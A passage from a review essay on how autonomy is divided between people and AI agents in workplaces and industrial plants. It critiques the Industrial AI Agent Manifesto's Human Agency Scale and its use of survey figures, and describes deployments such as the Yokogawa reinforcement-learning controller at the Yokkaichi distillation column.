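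In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, the radiologist already had the final say and wanted better information for using it. The worker at the chain wanted to know why the schedule kept putting the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was the real reason. Approving each day's schedule would not have answered this, because any unfairness lay in the pattern over several weeks.

The same applies to the shop's refund agent. A supervisor who says she wants oversight might be happy to read a sample of refunds every Friday and change the rules when she finds a mistake. If the shop instead sends her all 300 refunds for approval, she has much more work and takes the blame for any mistakes she misses. It would be more useful to ask her whether a refund should wait for her approval, and who should answer for it if she gets it wrong, than to ask how much human involvement she wants.

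Only Choudhuri and colleagues come close to measuring this distinction, and they inferred the rights from what people wrote. They found that most developers would go no further than letting AI act with approval, but this may not hold for other jobs. Developers already review one another's code before it takes effect, so an approval step for AI fits their routine. A travel agent or payroll clerk may have no such routine.

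### Other countries and manual work

All the studies described so far drew on people in the United States, except the Microsoft survey, whose respondents were mostly in North America. For *What is Work For?* (2026), the researchers and the polling organisation More in Common surveyed working adults in four countries in June and July 2026: 2,032 in Denmark, 2,072 in India, 2,052 in the United Kingdom and 2,078 in the United States. They set quotas for age, gender, education, region and other characteristics to make each sample resemble the country's adult working population.

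The survey is about the value of work beyond pay, a broader subject than how much autonomy an AI agent should have. People in India showed the strongest attachment to work, but the researchers advise caution because online surveys there disproportionately reach educated, urban, white-collar people. Attachment to work also doesn't show how someone would divide it with an AI, since a person who loves a job may be the most eager to hand over its paperwork.

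Factory and plant operators hardly appear in the studies that ask about particular tasks. WORKBank left out physical work, and Ranjit and colleagues concentrated on computer tasks. The closest participants in Lee and colleagues' study were two crew members at a chain where an AI system set their schedules.

Ranjit and colleagues publish figures for factory work, but they come from GPT-4o playing both the worker and the developer. The simulated workers and developers differ more in factory work than in any other sector over whether an AI should be straightforward or polite, with a gap of 2.78 points. These figures are weak evidence of what operators think. When GPT-4o played a lawyer, it rated drafting wills and contracts 0 out of 4 for pointlessness, while people who do that work rated it 1.93, so GPT-4o's score did not reflect the discontent that a survey of workers is meant to find.

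Equipment operators may well want a different level of AI autonomy than office workers do. A developer can usually reverse a bad change to a program, but an AI that opens the wrong valve could injure an operator standing nearby. Operators might therefore insist on approving every action, or they might prefer an automatic shutdown that needs no approval, since a delay can also injure people. Their preference probably depends on the action, and they are the ones to ask.

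## The Human Agency Scale for industrial AI

In February 2026 the Digital Twin Consortium published a version of the Human Agency Scale for refineries, mines, power grids and similar workplaces. The consortium has over 200 members interested in digital twins, which are computer models that track the state of real equipment. *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026) sets out ten "laws" for AI agents in places where a mistake can injure people, and the scale is part of the eighth.

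Pieter van Schalkwyk, the lead author, is the chief executive of XMPro, which sells software for running AI agents in industrial plants. He and Sean Whiteley of Axomem co-chair the working group that produced the document. A month after the document came out, *Ten Laws for Trustworthy Industrial Autonomy* (van Schalkwyk, 2026) presented an XMPro product, IndustrialClaw, as an implementation of the ten laws.

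Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley open by claiming to establish "the definitive requirements" for AI agents in safety-critical industry. The last page carries a disclaimer that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the consortium's. Vendors help write many industrial standards, usually alongside their competitors, but here the lead author came from one vendor. In a comparison table, the Manifesto's own standard gets a tick in all twelve rows, while general AI platforms get a full tick in none. The accompanying checklist for evaluating vendors is best read as one vendor's view of what matters.

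### Five levels, numbered the other way

Law 8 requires autonomy levels to map to human roles, approvals and safety criticality (how much harm a failure could do). Higher autonomy requires more structured safety. The table lists the five levels, each with the Stanford level it reverses and the figure that van Schalkwyk and Whiteley label "worker preference".

| Level | Who runs the work | Stanford level | "Worker preference" |
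| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAS 1, human-driven | A person has complete control and uses AI as a basic tool | H5 | 1.0% |
| HAS 2, human-assisted | A person drives, with limited AI support | H4 | 16.3% |
| HAS 3, collaborative | The person and the AI share decisions | H3 | 45.2% |
| HAS 4, AI-assisted | The AI manages most operations, with a person at decision points | H2 | 35.6% |
| HAS 5, AI-driven | The AI fully automates routine, predictable operations | H1 | 1.9% |

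In *Human Agency Controls*, Van Schalkwyk explains that XMPro inverted Stanford's scale to match the levels for self-driving cars, which industrial users already know. That is a sensible reason for changing the numbering but not for keeping the name, because "Level 5 on the Human Agency Scale" can now mean either that a person must be involved throughout (Stanford) or that the AI does everything (XMPro).

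Reversing the numbers on the Stanford scale does not reliably convert them to the industrial scale, because the Stanford scale measures how much a task needs a person's contribution, while the industrial scale describes who runs the operation. Suppose an agent plans a week's maintenance but can't finish until a supervisor tells it which crane is free. On the Stanford scale the task is at H4, because the agent fails without human input. Reversing that number would give HAS 2, where a person leads the work. But the task is probably at HAS 4 on the industrial scale, because the AI does most of the work and a person contributes at one decision point.

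### From a plan to a moving valve

Under Law 4, an agent can observe the plant, reason about it and submit a plan, but it has no direct connection to a valve or motor. Validation software checks the plan against written rules, such as equipment limits and operating procedures. If the plan passes, the plant's control system carries it out.

A language model's reasoning may vary even when the situation is the same, so Law 1 requires deterministic checking and execution, so that identical plant conditions always produce the same validated action. Conventional controllers and safety instrumented systems (separate equipment that brings a dangerous process to a safe state) still handle emergencies that need a reaction within a second.

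Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley call the software check "validation layer approval", but it doesn't require a person's approval. A plant could therefore meet the requirement for approval before execution without giving anyone an approval right.

The plant's condition determines how freely the agent may act. In the green zone, the agent has full autonomy. In the yellow zone, it acts and notifies a person, and in the red zone, a person must become involved within a defined time. Deterministic safety systems take over if the plant leaves its safe operating envelope, which is the range of pressure, temperature and other conditions within which it may run. The paper does not specify the zones' boundaries or the time limit for the red zone, so each site has to set them.

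The agent's training matters too. The Manifesto adapts a scheme of four combinations from *Autonomous Operations*, an LNS Research blog post by the industrial analyst Niels Erik Andersen.

| Plant conditions | The agent's training covers the situation | The situation is new to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within safe limits | The agent may operate autonomously | A person guides the operation |
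| Beyond safe limits | A deterministic safety system overrides the agent | A person takes control immediately |

LNS Research says the most deceptive case is an unsafe condition that the agent has trained on, because that experience may look reassuring. Nobody can guarantee what a probabilistic system will do, so the plant may record the agent's recommendations but should not act on them automatically.

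The zones and the four combinations can conflict. Suppose a refinery starts processing a crude oil that is new to the agent, and every temperature stays normal. The green zone permits full autonomy, but the table calls for human guidance. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley do not state which rule takes priority, though a cautious site would apply the stricter one.

They also give each agent one of five authorisation levels.

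| Authorisation level | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| 1, read-only | Monitor |
| 2, advisory | Recommend actions but not execute them |
| 3, conditional execute | Act in the green zone only |
| 4, supervised execute | Act in the yellow zone and notify a person |
| 5, safety override | Override other agents on safety grounds |

Human authority takes precedence over all five levels. Each level limits a single agent, whereas a HAS level describes how people and AI share an operation, and the Manifesto does not map one scale to the other. A HAS 4 operation might use a read-only agent to look for leaks, a level 3 agent to adjust temperatures and a level 5 agent to stop the adjustments. The Manifesto also numbers its deployment stages, certification levels and maturity levels, so "level 4" is ambiguous unless the scale is named.

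When conditions worsen or equipment fails, control moves down a fallback sequence:

1. The agent operates normally.
2. The agent has less autonomy and people oversee it more closely.
3. Rule-based automation runs the plant without the agent.
4. People run the plant and the agent advises them.
5. People run the plant alone.

Safety-critical functions must switch to a backup in under five seconds, and safe operation must not depend on a cloud connection. Van Schalkwyk adds that an operator must be able to stop the agent at every HAS level, and that turning the AI off must not make the plant less safe.

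That last condition depends on people as well as equipment. Operators who have watched an agent run the plant for a year may be out of practice when they have to run it themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues warned about this loss of skill in 2000. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley require operator training when the system enters service, but they don't require regular practice at running the plant without it.

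### A temperature change on a distillation column

The figures in this example are invented. A distillation column separates benzene from toluene by boiling point. Toluene boils at a higher temperature and leaves from the bottom. The control system holds a tray in the lower part of the column at 104 °C by adjusting the steam that heats the base. An agent calculates that lowering the setpoint to 102 °C would save steam and still leave the toluene pure enough to sell. The site has set its green zone at 101 to 106 °C, with a yellow zone extending three degrees further on each side.

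| Level | Who proposes 102 °C | Who approves it | Who executes it | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAS 1 | The operator, from trend charts | The operator | The operator enters the setpoint | The operator |
| HAS 2 | The operator, using the agent's forecast of steam use and purity | The operator | The operator enters the setpoint | The operator |
| HAS 3 | The agent or the operator, after comparing options | The operator | The control system, once the operator agrees | The operator, by refusing or by restoring 104 °C |
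| HAS 4 | The agent | Nobody for a routine change; the operator at agreed decision points | The control system | The operator, by overriding the agent |
| HAS 5 | The agent | Nobody | The control system | The operator, by overriding or stopping the agent |

The approval entries in the table are an interpretation, because van Schalkwyk and Whiteley describe each level in a phrase and do not name an approver. At every level, the validation software can reject the agent's plans, and the safety system can shut down the column.

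Suppose the agent makes its proposal at 3 a.m., while the operator is dealing with a failed pump. At HAS 3, the proposal waits and the plant uses a little more steam than it needs to. At HAS 4, the change goes through, and the operator may not notice it until later. If the agent has misjudged the mixture, benzene starts to build up in the toluene. The operator can restore 104 °C in seconds, but reversing the effects takes more work with every hour of delay. The column may take hours to settle, and the plant may have to distil the contaminated toluene again.

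The validation software might not catch the mistake, because 102 °C is within the temperature limits. Van Schalkwyk warns that an agent with only general knowledge can make recommendations for a distillation column that sound physically plausible but violate the column's constraints in ways only a specialist would notice. The software can enforce such a constraint only if a specialist has written it down.

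### Who may raise a level

To move the column from HAS 3 to HAS 4, the site must go through management of change, its formal procedure for reviewing and approving changes before they take effect. The operations manager, the safety manager and the plant manager must all approve the increase, based on a risk assessment and the results of an extended trial. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley class redrawing a safety zone, widening an agent's authorisation and adding capabilities as the same kind of change. The people who designed an agent may not approve it for production.

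Replacing the AI model needs only two signatures, from an AI engineer and the operations manager, supported by validation results, test data and a plan for restoring the old model. Leaving out the safety manager is odd, because a new model could change what the agent does as much as a higher autonomy level would. The reason may be that the new model still has to work within the same safety rules.

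The suggested route to higher autonomy has four stages.

| Stage | HAS levels | Typical duration | Pass marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, monitoring and alerts | 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 months | Under 5% false positives; over 80% adoption by operators |
| 2, advice to operators | 2 to 3 | 6 to 12 months | Operators accept over 60% of recommendations; decisions measurably improve |
| 3, maintenance coordination | 3 to 4 | 6 to 12 months | Unplanned downtime falls by over 20%; maintenance costs fall by over 15% |
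| 4, closed-loop optimisation | 4 to 5 | 12 months or more | People intervene less than 5% of the time; performance stays better |

At these speeds, a site would start stage 4 after 15 to 30 months. Several pass marks reward agreement more than accuracy. An operator who clicks "accept" on everything gives the agent a 100% acceptance rate, and a crew that has stopped checking will rarely intervene. The limit on false positives does not cover missed faults, so an agent that overlooked half the leaks could still pass stage 1. None of the marks counts near misses or departures from the safe operating envelope, which is surprising in a document about safety.

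The third stage also tests a different kind of work from the fourth, so an agent's success at scheduling repairs does not show that it can adjust a column's temperature.

Before a system enters full service, it must also run autonomously for at least 15 days without a break. XMPro advertises "15+" days of autonomous operation at a petrochemical site, which meets this threshold. Fifteen days is a short test for rare problems. If a type of upset happens about once a year, the chance of seeing it during the trial is roughly 4%. A trial in warm weather will also reveal little about how the agent handles winter problems such as frozen pipes.

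### Conflicting rules and missing approvers

Suppose the column is at HAS 4, the feed composition changes, and the agent chooses a new setpoint of 99.5 °C, which is in the yellow zone. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's human override rules and authorisation levels both allow the agent to act and notify a person, but their description of stage 4 calls for a human in the loop in the yellow zone. Their Law 8 also requires human validation for "boundary conditions", but they don't explain which conditions those are.

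With notification, which is level 7 on the 1978 scale, the temperature changes while the operator is still dealing with the pump. Level 5 puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, so the temperature stays at 102 °C until the operator answers. Two plants could both claim to follow the Manifesto while giving their operators very different rights.

Notification may also be weak protection in practice. According to the paper, operators face more than 1,000 alarms a day and monitor seven or more screens. That is more than one alarm every 86 seconds on average, so an operator could easily miss a message about a setpoint.

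Law 8's conformance criteria require clear decision authority at each level, but the scale does not assign any. HAS 3 is the hardest case because the operator and the agent share decisions, and if they disagree about a 102 °C setpoint, only one value can take effect. XMPro and its chief executive have since described HAS 3 in ways that give the operator different rights.

| Source | What happens at HAS 3 | What the operator holds |
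| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley | People and AI share decisions | Unclear |
| Van Schalkwyk | Agents start routine actions within approved boundaries, and people can override them | A veto right at most |
| XMPro | The AI proposes actions and executes them on approval | An approval right |

The descriptions vary even within a single page. Van Schalkwyk also describes HAS 3 as AI-augmented human decisions, with a person reviewing the recommendations. A plant manager who orders a "HAS 3" system should therefore specify in the contract whether the system must wait for approval before acting.

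HAS 4 is not much clearer. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley define it as the AI managing most operations, but they also group it with HAS 3 under the phrase "Advise me what to do", which contradicts the definition because an agent that only advises doesn't manage operations.

Operators have no direct say in raising the agent's level, although they will have to catch its mistakes afterward. Their views count only through the adoption and acceptance rates in the first two stages. Among people on shift, the operations supervisor comes closest to approving a change, by signing minor rule updates with a process engineer. An operator might know things that the three managers might not, such as that the night crew is already too busy to supervise an agent.

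The comparison with cars adds to the confusion. The Manifesto lists the SAE standard, J3016, among its references, but van Schalkwyk matches the levels one by one in his company article. He equates HAS 3 with SAE Level 3, which he describes as conditional automation with active oversight by an alert driver. Under the SAE standard, however, drivers have to keep watching the road only up to Level 2. An operator who knew the SAE definition might therefore look away from a process that van Schalkwyk says needs an active human partner.

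He also equates HAS 5 with SAE Level 5, which covers every road a human could drive. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley limit HAS 5 to routine, predictable operations within safety boundaries, which makes it more like SAE Level 4.

### The worker preference column

The figures printed as "worker preference" are Stanford's shares of occupations, listed in reverse order. Van Schalkwyk correctly describes them as shares of occupations when he lists the levels. Later in the article, however, he writes that 45.2% of workers prefer HAS 3, and he recommends it as the default setting for that reason.

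He also reports that 61.5% of workers prefer high human involvement, which he defines as HAS 1 to HAS 3. The shares for those levels add up to 62.5%, so he seems to have left out HAS 1. His figure also depends on counting the middle level, HAS 3, as high human involvement. Grouping it with the upper levels instead would put 82.7% of occupations at HAS 3 to HAS 5, and a vendor could use the same data to argue that workers want a great deal of automation.

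The data provide little evidence about plant work because Shao and colleagues left out physical tasks. Power dispatchers, whose control-room work is among the closest in the survey to a plant operator's, mostly chose H4. When the scale is reversed, H4 corresponds to HAS 2, one level below the default that van Schalkwyk recommends.

The figures are hard to check because Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley attribute them to a 2024 study from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called "The Future of Work: Human-AI Collaboration Study." They come from *Future of Work with AI Agents*, published in 2025, and Shao and colleagues began collecting the data only in January of that year. The Digital Economy Lab helped support the research, which may explain part of the mistake.

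### Where the 67% comes from

To support Law 8, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write that 67% of organisations require human oversight of AI agents, citing Andersen's post for LNS Research. The post does not contain that number. It reports a survey about supply networks in which 33% of respondents wanted AI agents to be responsible for taking actions without human intervention, 17% wanted agents to be accountable for those actions as well, and 4% wanted no agents.

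Van Schalkwyk writes that about 33% of organisations want agents to act without human intervention and "the remaining 67%" prefer some degree of human oversight. He appears to have calculated the 67% by subtracting 33 from 100. That remainder includes the 4% who wanted no agents and may also include the 17% who wanted the most autonomous ones.

The survey question asked which option "best describes" the software respondents wanted, which suggests that each person chose one answer. In that case, the share who wanted agents with some human involvement was at most

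100 − 33 − 17 − 4 = 46%

If the 17% were instead a subgroup of the 33%, the share would be at most 63%. Either way, the Manifesto presents what respondents said they wanted as what their organisations "require". LNS Research does not give the number of respondents in the post. A supply network is also a different setting from a reactor or a distillation column, because a planning agent that orders too many bearings wastes money but is unlikely to start a fire.

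Van Schalkwyk treats the 61.5% from Stanford and the 67% from LNS Research as agreeing "precisely", and concludes that together they validate XMPro's approach. Their closeness is a coincidence, because the 61.5% is a mistaken sum of occupations and the 67% is the remainder from a survey about something else.

### How the authors could reply

*Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* is only a first version. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley expect implementation to vary by field and promise separate guides for healthcare, manufacturing, energy and others. A hospital and a mine would give approval rights to different people, but a general scale could still specify whether anybody has to approve an action at HAS 3 and leave each field to choose the job title.

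A possible reply about the operators' role is that changes to agents follow the same procedure as changes to a plant's control systems, so a site that already consults its operators about control systems would consult them about agents too. This is reasonable for well-run sites, but it leaves operators at other sites with no protection.

A better defence is that the safety argument does not depend on either survey. Deleting the worker preference column and the 67% would not change any of the rules. Safety would still come from keeping the agent away from the valves, checking its plans against fixed limits and having independent equipment ready to shut down the plant. Unlike an approval right, these measures protect the plant even when the operator is tired or busy. They are probably the most useful part of the document.

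However, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley go too far when they promise that safety is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted". The validation software relies on sensor readings and written limits, and both can be wrong. If a thermometer on the column reads three degrees low, the column will run three degrees hotter than the setpoint the software approved. If engineers replace the trays and nobody updates the limits, the software will enforce the old ones. IEC 61508, a safety standard that van Schalkwyk and Whiteley list as part of their framework, grades safety functions by their probability of failure.

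### Adoption since February 2026

The consortium wants to turn the Manifesto into formal standards. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley report work with a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They also say that consortium members including NIST, the US standards agency, and the testing company TÜV SÜD are helping to develop the framework. This collaboration does not mean that these organizations endorse it. In May 2026, the Manifesto's public repository still held only version 1.0.

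The authors also plan a certification scheme with four levels, from a review of design documents to "bonded autonomy". At the top level, an independent body would verify the agent's record and an insurer would cover the consequences of its decisions. Premiums would depend on how well the site complied with the ten laws. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to check whether the rules work. It would also need enough accident data to price the risk, and neither the Manifesto nor the announcements name an insurer that offers such a policy.

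In XMPro's press release, van Schalkwyk argues that companies with a framework like this will reach autonomous operation faster because they can show regulators, boards and operators what constrains their agents. That is plausible, but he doesn't offer the regulator's decision or comparison between sites needed to confirm it.

Most public signs of adoption come from XMPro. Van Schalkwyk reports that a large mining company has reached HAS 5 at more than 200 facilities, but he doesn't name the company or describe what the agents do there. He made this claim less than a month after the Manifesto came out, while the Manifesto's timetable allows 18 months or more to reach that level. The mining company must therefore have started long before the ten laws were published, so its progress is not evidence that following them works. Independent assessments are scarce, so operators considering the framework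 must rely mostly on the Manifesto and its lead author's account of it.

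## AI in working plants and mines

An AI was setting the valves on a working distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, four years before the Manifesto came out. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first test and sold that part of its business to the ENEOS group in April 2022, so later reports call it the ENEOS Materials plant. Nearly all the published information about the column comes from its owners or from Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the AI.

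### Two valves in Yokkaichi

Butadiene is hard to separate because other substances in the mixture boil at almost the same temperature. The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. The supply of waste heat varied, and rain or snow could quickly upset the column. Conventional automatic control couldn't cope with these changes, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

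Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed FKDPP, a reinforcement learning program rather than a language model. It sets valve openings directly, whereas the agent in the benzene example only proposed a new target temperature for a conventional controller to maintain.

The project began in August 2020 and gave the AI control in steps.

| Step | What the AI did | What the operators did | Nearest level on the 1978 scale |
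| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation and checks | Learned on a simulator, then produced settings that engineers compared with plant data | Adjusted the valves as before | 1 |
| Manual entry, for six months | Recommended valve settings | Typed in the settings they accepted | 4 |
| Direct control, from 17 January 2022 | Set both valves | Watched, and could stop the AI | 7 |

The project skipped levels 5 and 6, where the operator approves or vetoes each action. This was probably sensible, because approving 96 rounds of adjustments a day would have interrupted the operator almost as often as before.

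During direct control, fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active. Operators could switch the AI off and return to the ordinary control system. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

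The AI ran the column for 35 days, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2022) reported that people had little to do but monitor it and that all the product was fit to ship. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the companies had decided in advance to count the test as a success only if the AI stayed in control for at least 30 days. An operator who stopped the AI on day 20 could therefore have spoiled the test. This makes the lack of manual takeovers partly evidence that the AI worked and partly evidence that nervous operators held back.

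Hasegawa writes that the column already met its specification most of the time under manual control, so the product quality is also less striking than it sounds. The energy saving matters more. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The figure covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa did not publish the underlying measurements or say which period of manual control it used for comparison.

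ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after it had run for almost a year through temperature changes of about 40°C. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa's accounts differ on how well the original model lasted. In 2023 the company stated that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In the interviews with plant staff, it reports that a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day test. Both could be true if the old model still worked or if the 2023 statement refers to a later shutdown, but it is unclear how much change one model has remained usable through.

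The staff are confident that they can return to normal operation if the AI fails. That would mean adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. Operators have not done this routinely since 2022, and recent recruits may never have done it. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on dividing decisions between people and AI, suggests that automated systems should occasionally hand work back so that people keep their skills. Neither company has described doing this at Yokkaichi.

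### Yokogawa's levels of plant autonomy

Yokogawa's *IA2IA, what it means* grades whole facilities. The company distinguishes automation, which follows a programmed sequence, from autonomy, which involves learning and adapting to situations nobody programmed for.

| Level | What the plant does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1, manual or semi-automated | Automates some production processes | Carry out many operations by hand, with paper instructions |
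| 2, automated | Automates most production processes | Take responsibility for safety and deal with anything abnormal |
| 3, semi-autonomous | Combines ordinary automation with some autonomous components | Coordinate the components |
| 4, autonomous orchestration | Runs most equipment autonomously and in coordination, under certain conditions | Do many remaining tasks, and take over when the conditions do not hold |
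| 5, autonomous operations | Runs itself and coordinates with supply-chain partners | Nothing |

Yokogawa does not place the Yokkaichi plant on this scale. Level 3 fits best, because AI controls one column autonomously while people and conventional automation run the rest of the plant. The plant only just fits, since Yokogawa expects a Level 3 company to have a range of autonomous components. A plant with fifty AI-controlled columns could also be at Level 3.

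The consultancy ARC Advisory Group also has a scale from 0 to 5 but defines the levels differently. At ARC's Level 4, a system makes certain operating decisions itself, such as starting a standby pump when the main one fails, and notifies the operators. Conventional automation can do that, so a plant without any learning system might be at Level 4 on ARC's scale and Level 2 on Yokogawa's.

Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports a Schneider Electric survey in which 400 energy and chemicals executives rated their organisations at an average of 3.52 on ARC's scale. They aimed for 4.02 by 2030, which the article equates with 80% autonomy. That percentage means little because the steps on ARC's scale, like those on the 1978 scale, are not equal. The average also looks high, given that Sundeep Ravande, whose company sells software to such plants, says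 in the same article that many of its customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

### Results at other plants

Yokogawa has since installed several FKDPP agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases. According to Yokogawa (2025), early results showed that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and needed much less manual intervention. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures in October 2025. They had introduced it in three phases, each covering more of the unit, whereas at Yokkaichi the AI gained more authority over the same equipment.

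The AI that runs a butadiene unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery is a different system from the one at the Yokkaichi column. *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that ENEOS developed the Kawasaki system with the company Preferred Networks. It also operates a crude-oil distillation unit, where it controls 24 key factors and monitors 930 sensors, a much larger job than setting two valves.

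Researchers without a product to sell have reported more mixed results. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI that ran the heating network of a research factory in Germany. Every three minutes, the AI chose whether to run two generators and a boiler and whether to store heat. It operated stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. The simulator's energy totals had been off by 5% to 6% in a two-day check, and the real system had too few temperature sensors to measure the stored heat exactly. Lademann and colleagues note that most studies of this kind are done only in simulation.

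The research factory also handles takeovers differently from Yokkaichi. If the temperature in a storage tank leaves its permitted range, a rule-based controller takes over, and the AI resumes when the temperature returns to normal. The controller takes over even if an operator misses the problem or hesitates to press a button, but the AI can also resume before anyone has found out what went wrong.

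### Three settings for a mine dispatcher

These systems all use reinforcement learning for a narrow control problem. According to the review *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents built on language models are at an earlier stage in industry, where they often follow predefined workflows and remain limited in controlling processes. The mining company Eramet is testing a prototype of such an agent at a working site. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes how the prototype is meant to help dispatchers, who coordinate trucks, shovels and other equipment from a control room.

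A dispatcher types a question, such as why performance fell last week. A coordinating agent passes parts of it to specialised agents and then combines their findings. One specialised agent analyses equipment downtime, and another analyses the trucks' loading and hauling cycles. The agents work on a timescale of minutes and leave split-second control to the mine's existing systems.

The prototype has three autonomy settings. Guerin and colleagues also propose what an agent should achieve before a mine uses it at each one.

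| Setting | Who acts | Proposed standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion | The agent proposes and the dispatcher decides | Better results than a dispatcher working without it |
| Approval | The agent acts once the dispatcher agrees | 90% success on tasks, weighted by importance, and 85% of the intermediate steps correct |
| Automatic | The agent acts alone, but only on a list of reversible actions that people authorised beforehand | Stricter than for approval |

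Staff choose a setting for each type of situation and each agent. For example, a mine could let an agent reorder the queue at a shovel automatically, require approval when the same agent responds to a storm, and limit a newer agent to suggestions in both cases. Safety-critical and irreversible actions always go to a human dispatcher.

In the current prototype, this protection depends entirely on people choosing the right settings. The design includes a separate check of each action against health, safety and environmental rules, but the prototype doesn't enforce it yet. Suppose a mine lists "send a truck by another route" as a reversible action, and one of the routes passes an area that staff are clearing for blasting. A rule check could block the truck, but without one the agent could treat the trip as routine. The working safeguards check data formats, the agents' access rights and the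 number of requests, and keep a log that nobody can alter. They would help investigators reconstruct the mistake but wouldn't detect the danger.

Guerin and colleagues say they have not evaluated the prototype's performance or safety. Between 7 April and 30 June 2026, a few dispatchers used it on 31 days and asked an estimated 40 to 70 questions. The paper gives details of four: a weekly review, a monthly review, a five-week trend and a diagnosis of one piece of equipment. The answers took 70 to 130 seconds and cost $0.28 to $0.42 each. Nobody compared them with a dispatcher's own answers or checked them against a set of correct ones. All four questions were requests for analysis, so they provide no evidence about how the approval and automatic settings work when an agent changes something in the mine.

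The proposed standards are also untested, and the 90% figure is poorly justified. Guerin and colleagues describe it as consistent with a safety grade in IEC 61508 that allows a dangerous failure in 0.1% to 1% of the times the safety function has to act. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time fails 10% of the time, at least ten times as often. Many of those failures would be harmless, and a dispatcher might catch others, but the safety standard does not support the 90% figure. The researchers call it a starting point and plan to have dispatchers and supervisors help set the final values.

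### Full autonomy on offer, assisted mode in use

HighByte, an American software company, sells a system that collects data from factory equipment and passes it to other software. Its AI agent can write and edit the "pipelines" that carry this data. According to IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article that HighByte sponsored, a slider sets the agent to manual, assisted or fully autonomous. In assisted mode, the one used in production, the AI proposes changes that cover about 80% of the configuration work, and a person accepts or rejects each one. Aron Semle, HighByte's chief technology officer, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

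One reason given is that language models are inconsistent. Someone who asks the same question a thousand times will get a different and probably wrong answer at least once. The other reason is regulation, which is especially strict in pharmaceutical manufacturing. HighByte has no obvious commercial reason to criticise its own most advanced setting, so its caution is fairly credible. In August 2026, it released a second agent, which organises and labels factory data, and users again approve each change before it takes effect (HighByte, 2026).

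The approach may not suit the future the article predicts, with tens of thousands of agents on factory floors. If 10,000 agents each proposed one change a day and a person spent one minute reviewing each change, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts.

The agent edits data connections and does not operate machines, so a bad edit could mislead a maintenance team but would not open a valve. The article's two customer examples are even further from machine control. At the drug company Bayer, an agent fetches production reports that staff once had to collect from a clean room, and engineers decide exactly which data it can request. Alcon uses HighByte's software for predictive maintenance and quality monitoring in a contact lens plant. Operators make the decisions at both companies, but the article does not report that either one tried the autonomous mode and rejected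 it.

### A level for each action

An operator at Yokkaichi works with several levels of autonomy on the same shift. The AI moves two valves without needing approval, the interlocks act even if someone objects, and people coordinate the rest. Assigning a level to each action helps the operator know what to watch or stop, which a single "Level 3" for the whole plant does not. It also lets a company automate one troublesome task before the whole plant is ready.

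It is difficult to decide what counts as one action, and adjustments that depend on each other need the same approval setting. The two valves in Yokkaichi, for example, affect the same liquid level, and the AI's advantage comes partly from moving both at once. If ENEOS Materials had required approval for only one valve, the AI might have moved the other as part of a joint adjustment and then had to wait for approval to complete it.

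Each action also needs its own rule for what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. HiveMQ's industrial agents run without any approvals by default, but customers can change this setting. In one HiveMQ example, an agent asks for approval to stop a production line because a measurement has failed a quality check. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the line keeps running. That is reasonable if a faulty sensor caused the alarm, but costly if the line is making defective goods.

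The right autonomy setting may change even when the AI's action doesn't. Marx and colleagues describe an AI that inspects the paint on car parts and rejects faulty ones. It can work alone on familiar parts, but they recommend that a person check its work when a new part arrives. Eramet's settings for each type of situation allow for this, as long as a person or system recognises that the situation is new.

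There is very little published evidence on raising autonomy gradually. Yokkaichi is the best-documented case here, and it shows that a step-by-step introduction can lead to years of routine use, but not that the steps were necessary or that six months of manual entry was the right length. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have not published how often operators rejected the AI's settings in those months, although the Manifesto would make the operators' acceptance rate a condition for moving up a level. Aramco and Yokogawa have not reported what the Fadhili agents had to achieve before each new phase. None of these companies describes raising a level too early and having to lower it, though such an account would be especially useful to an engineer deciding when to let an AI control the valves.

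## Five levels defined by the user's role

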